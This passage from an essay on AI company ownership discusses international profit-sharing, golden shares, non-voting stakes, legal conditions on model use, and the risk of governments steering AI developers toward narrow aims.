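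International sharing has a poor record. The 1982 Law of the Sea treaty calls deep-seabed minerals the "common heritage of mankind" and requires countries to share the proceeds. The United States never ratified it, and commercial mining has not yet produced any proceeds. About 140 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they exempted American companies from most of it. For international sharing to happen, Americans would have to vote for it, or other countries would need something to bargain with, such as chip factories or access to their customers.

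### Votes, vetoes and conditions on use

A government's share of a company's profits can be entirely separate from its control over the company. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a single "golden share" that pays it nothing but lets it veto factory closures and some other decisions. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that officials might seek something similar from AI developers. A 99% non-voting stake, by contrast, would give the government almost all the profit but no say in the company's decisions.

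With voting control, the public's representatives could change what a model refuses to do. For example, they could stop it from helping a landlord find tenants too ill to move. Conditions on use can achieve the same thing without ownership if a law applies them to every developer or a government attaches them to subsidies. Courts could enforce such a law, and it could benefit people who aren't customers.

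But a government's aims can be as narrow as a founder's. Congress created TVA partly to help poor farmers, but by the mid-1950s about half of its electricity went to federal atomic plants. A government that held most of Anthropic's votes could have removed the contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons that the company refused to drop in February 2026.
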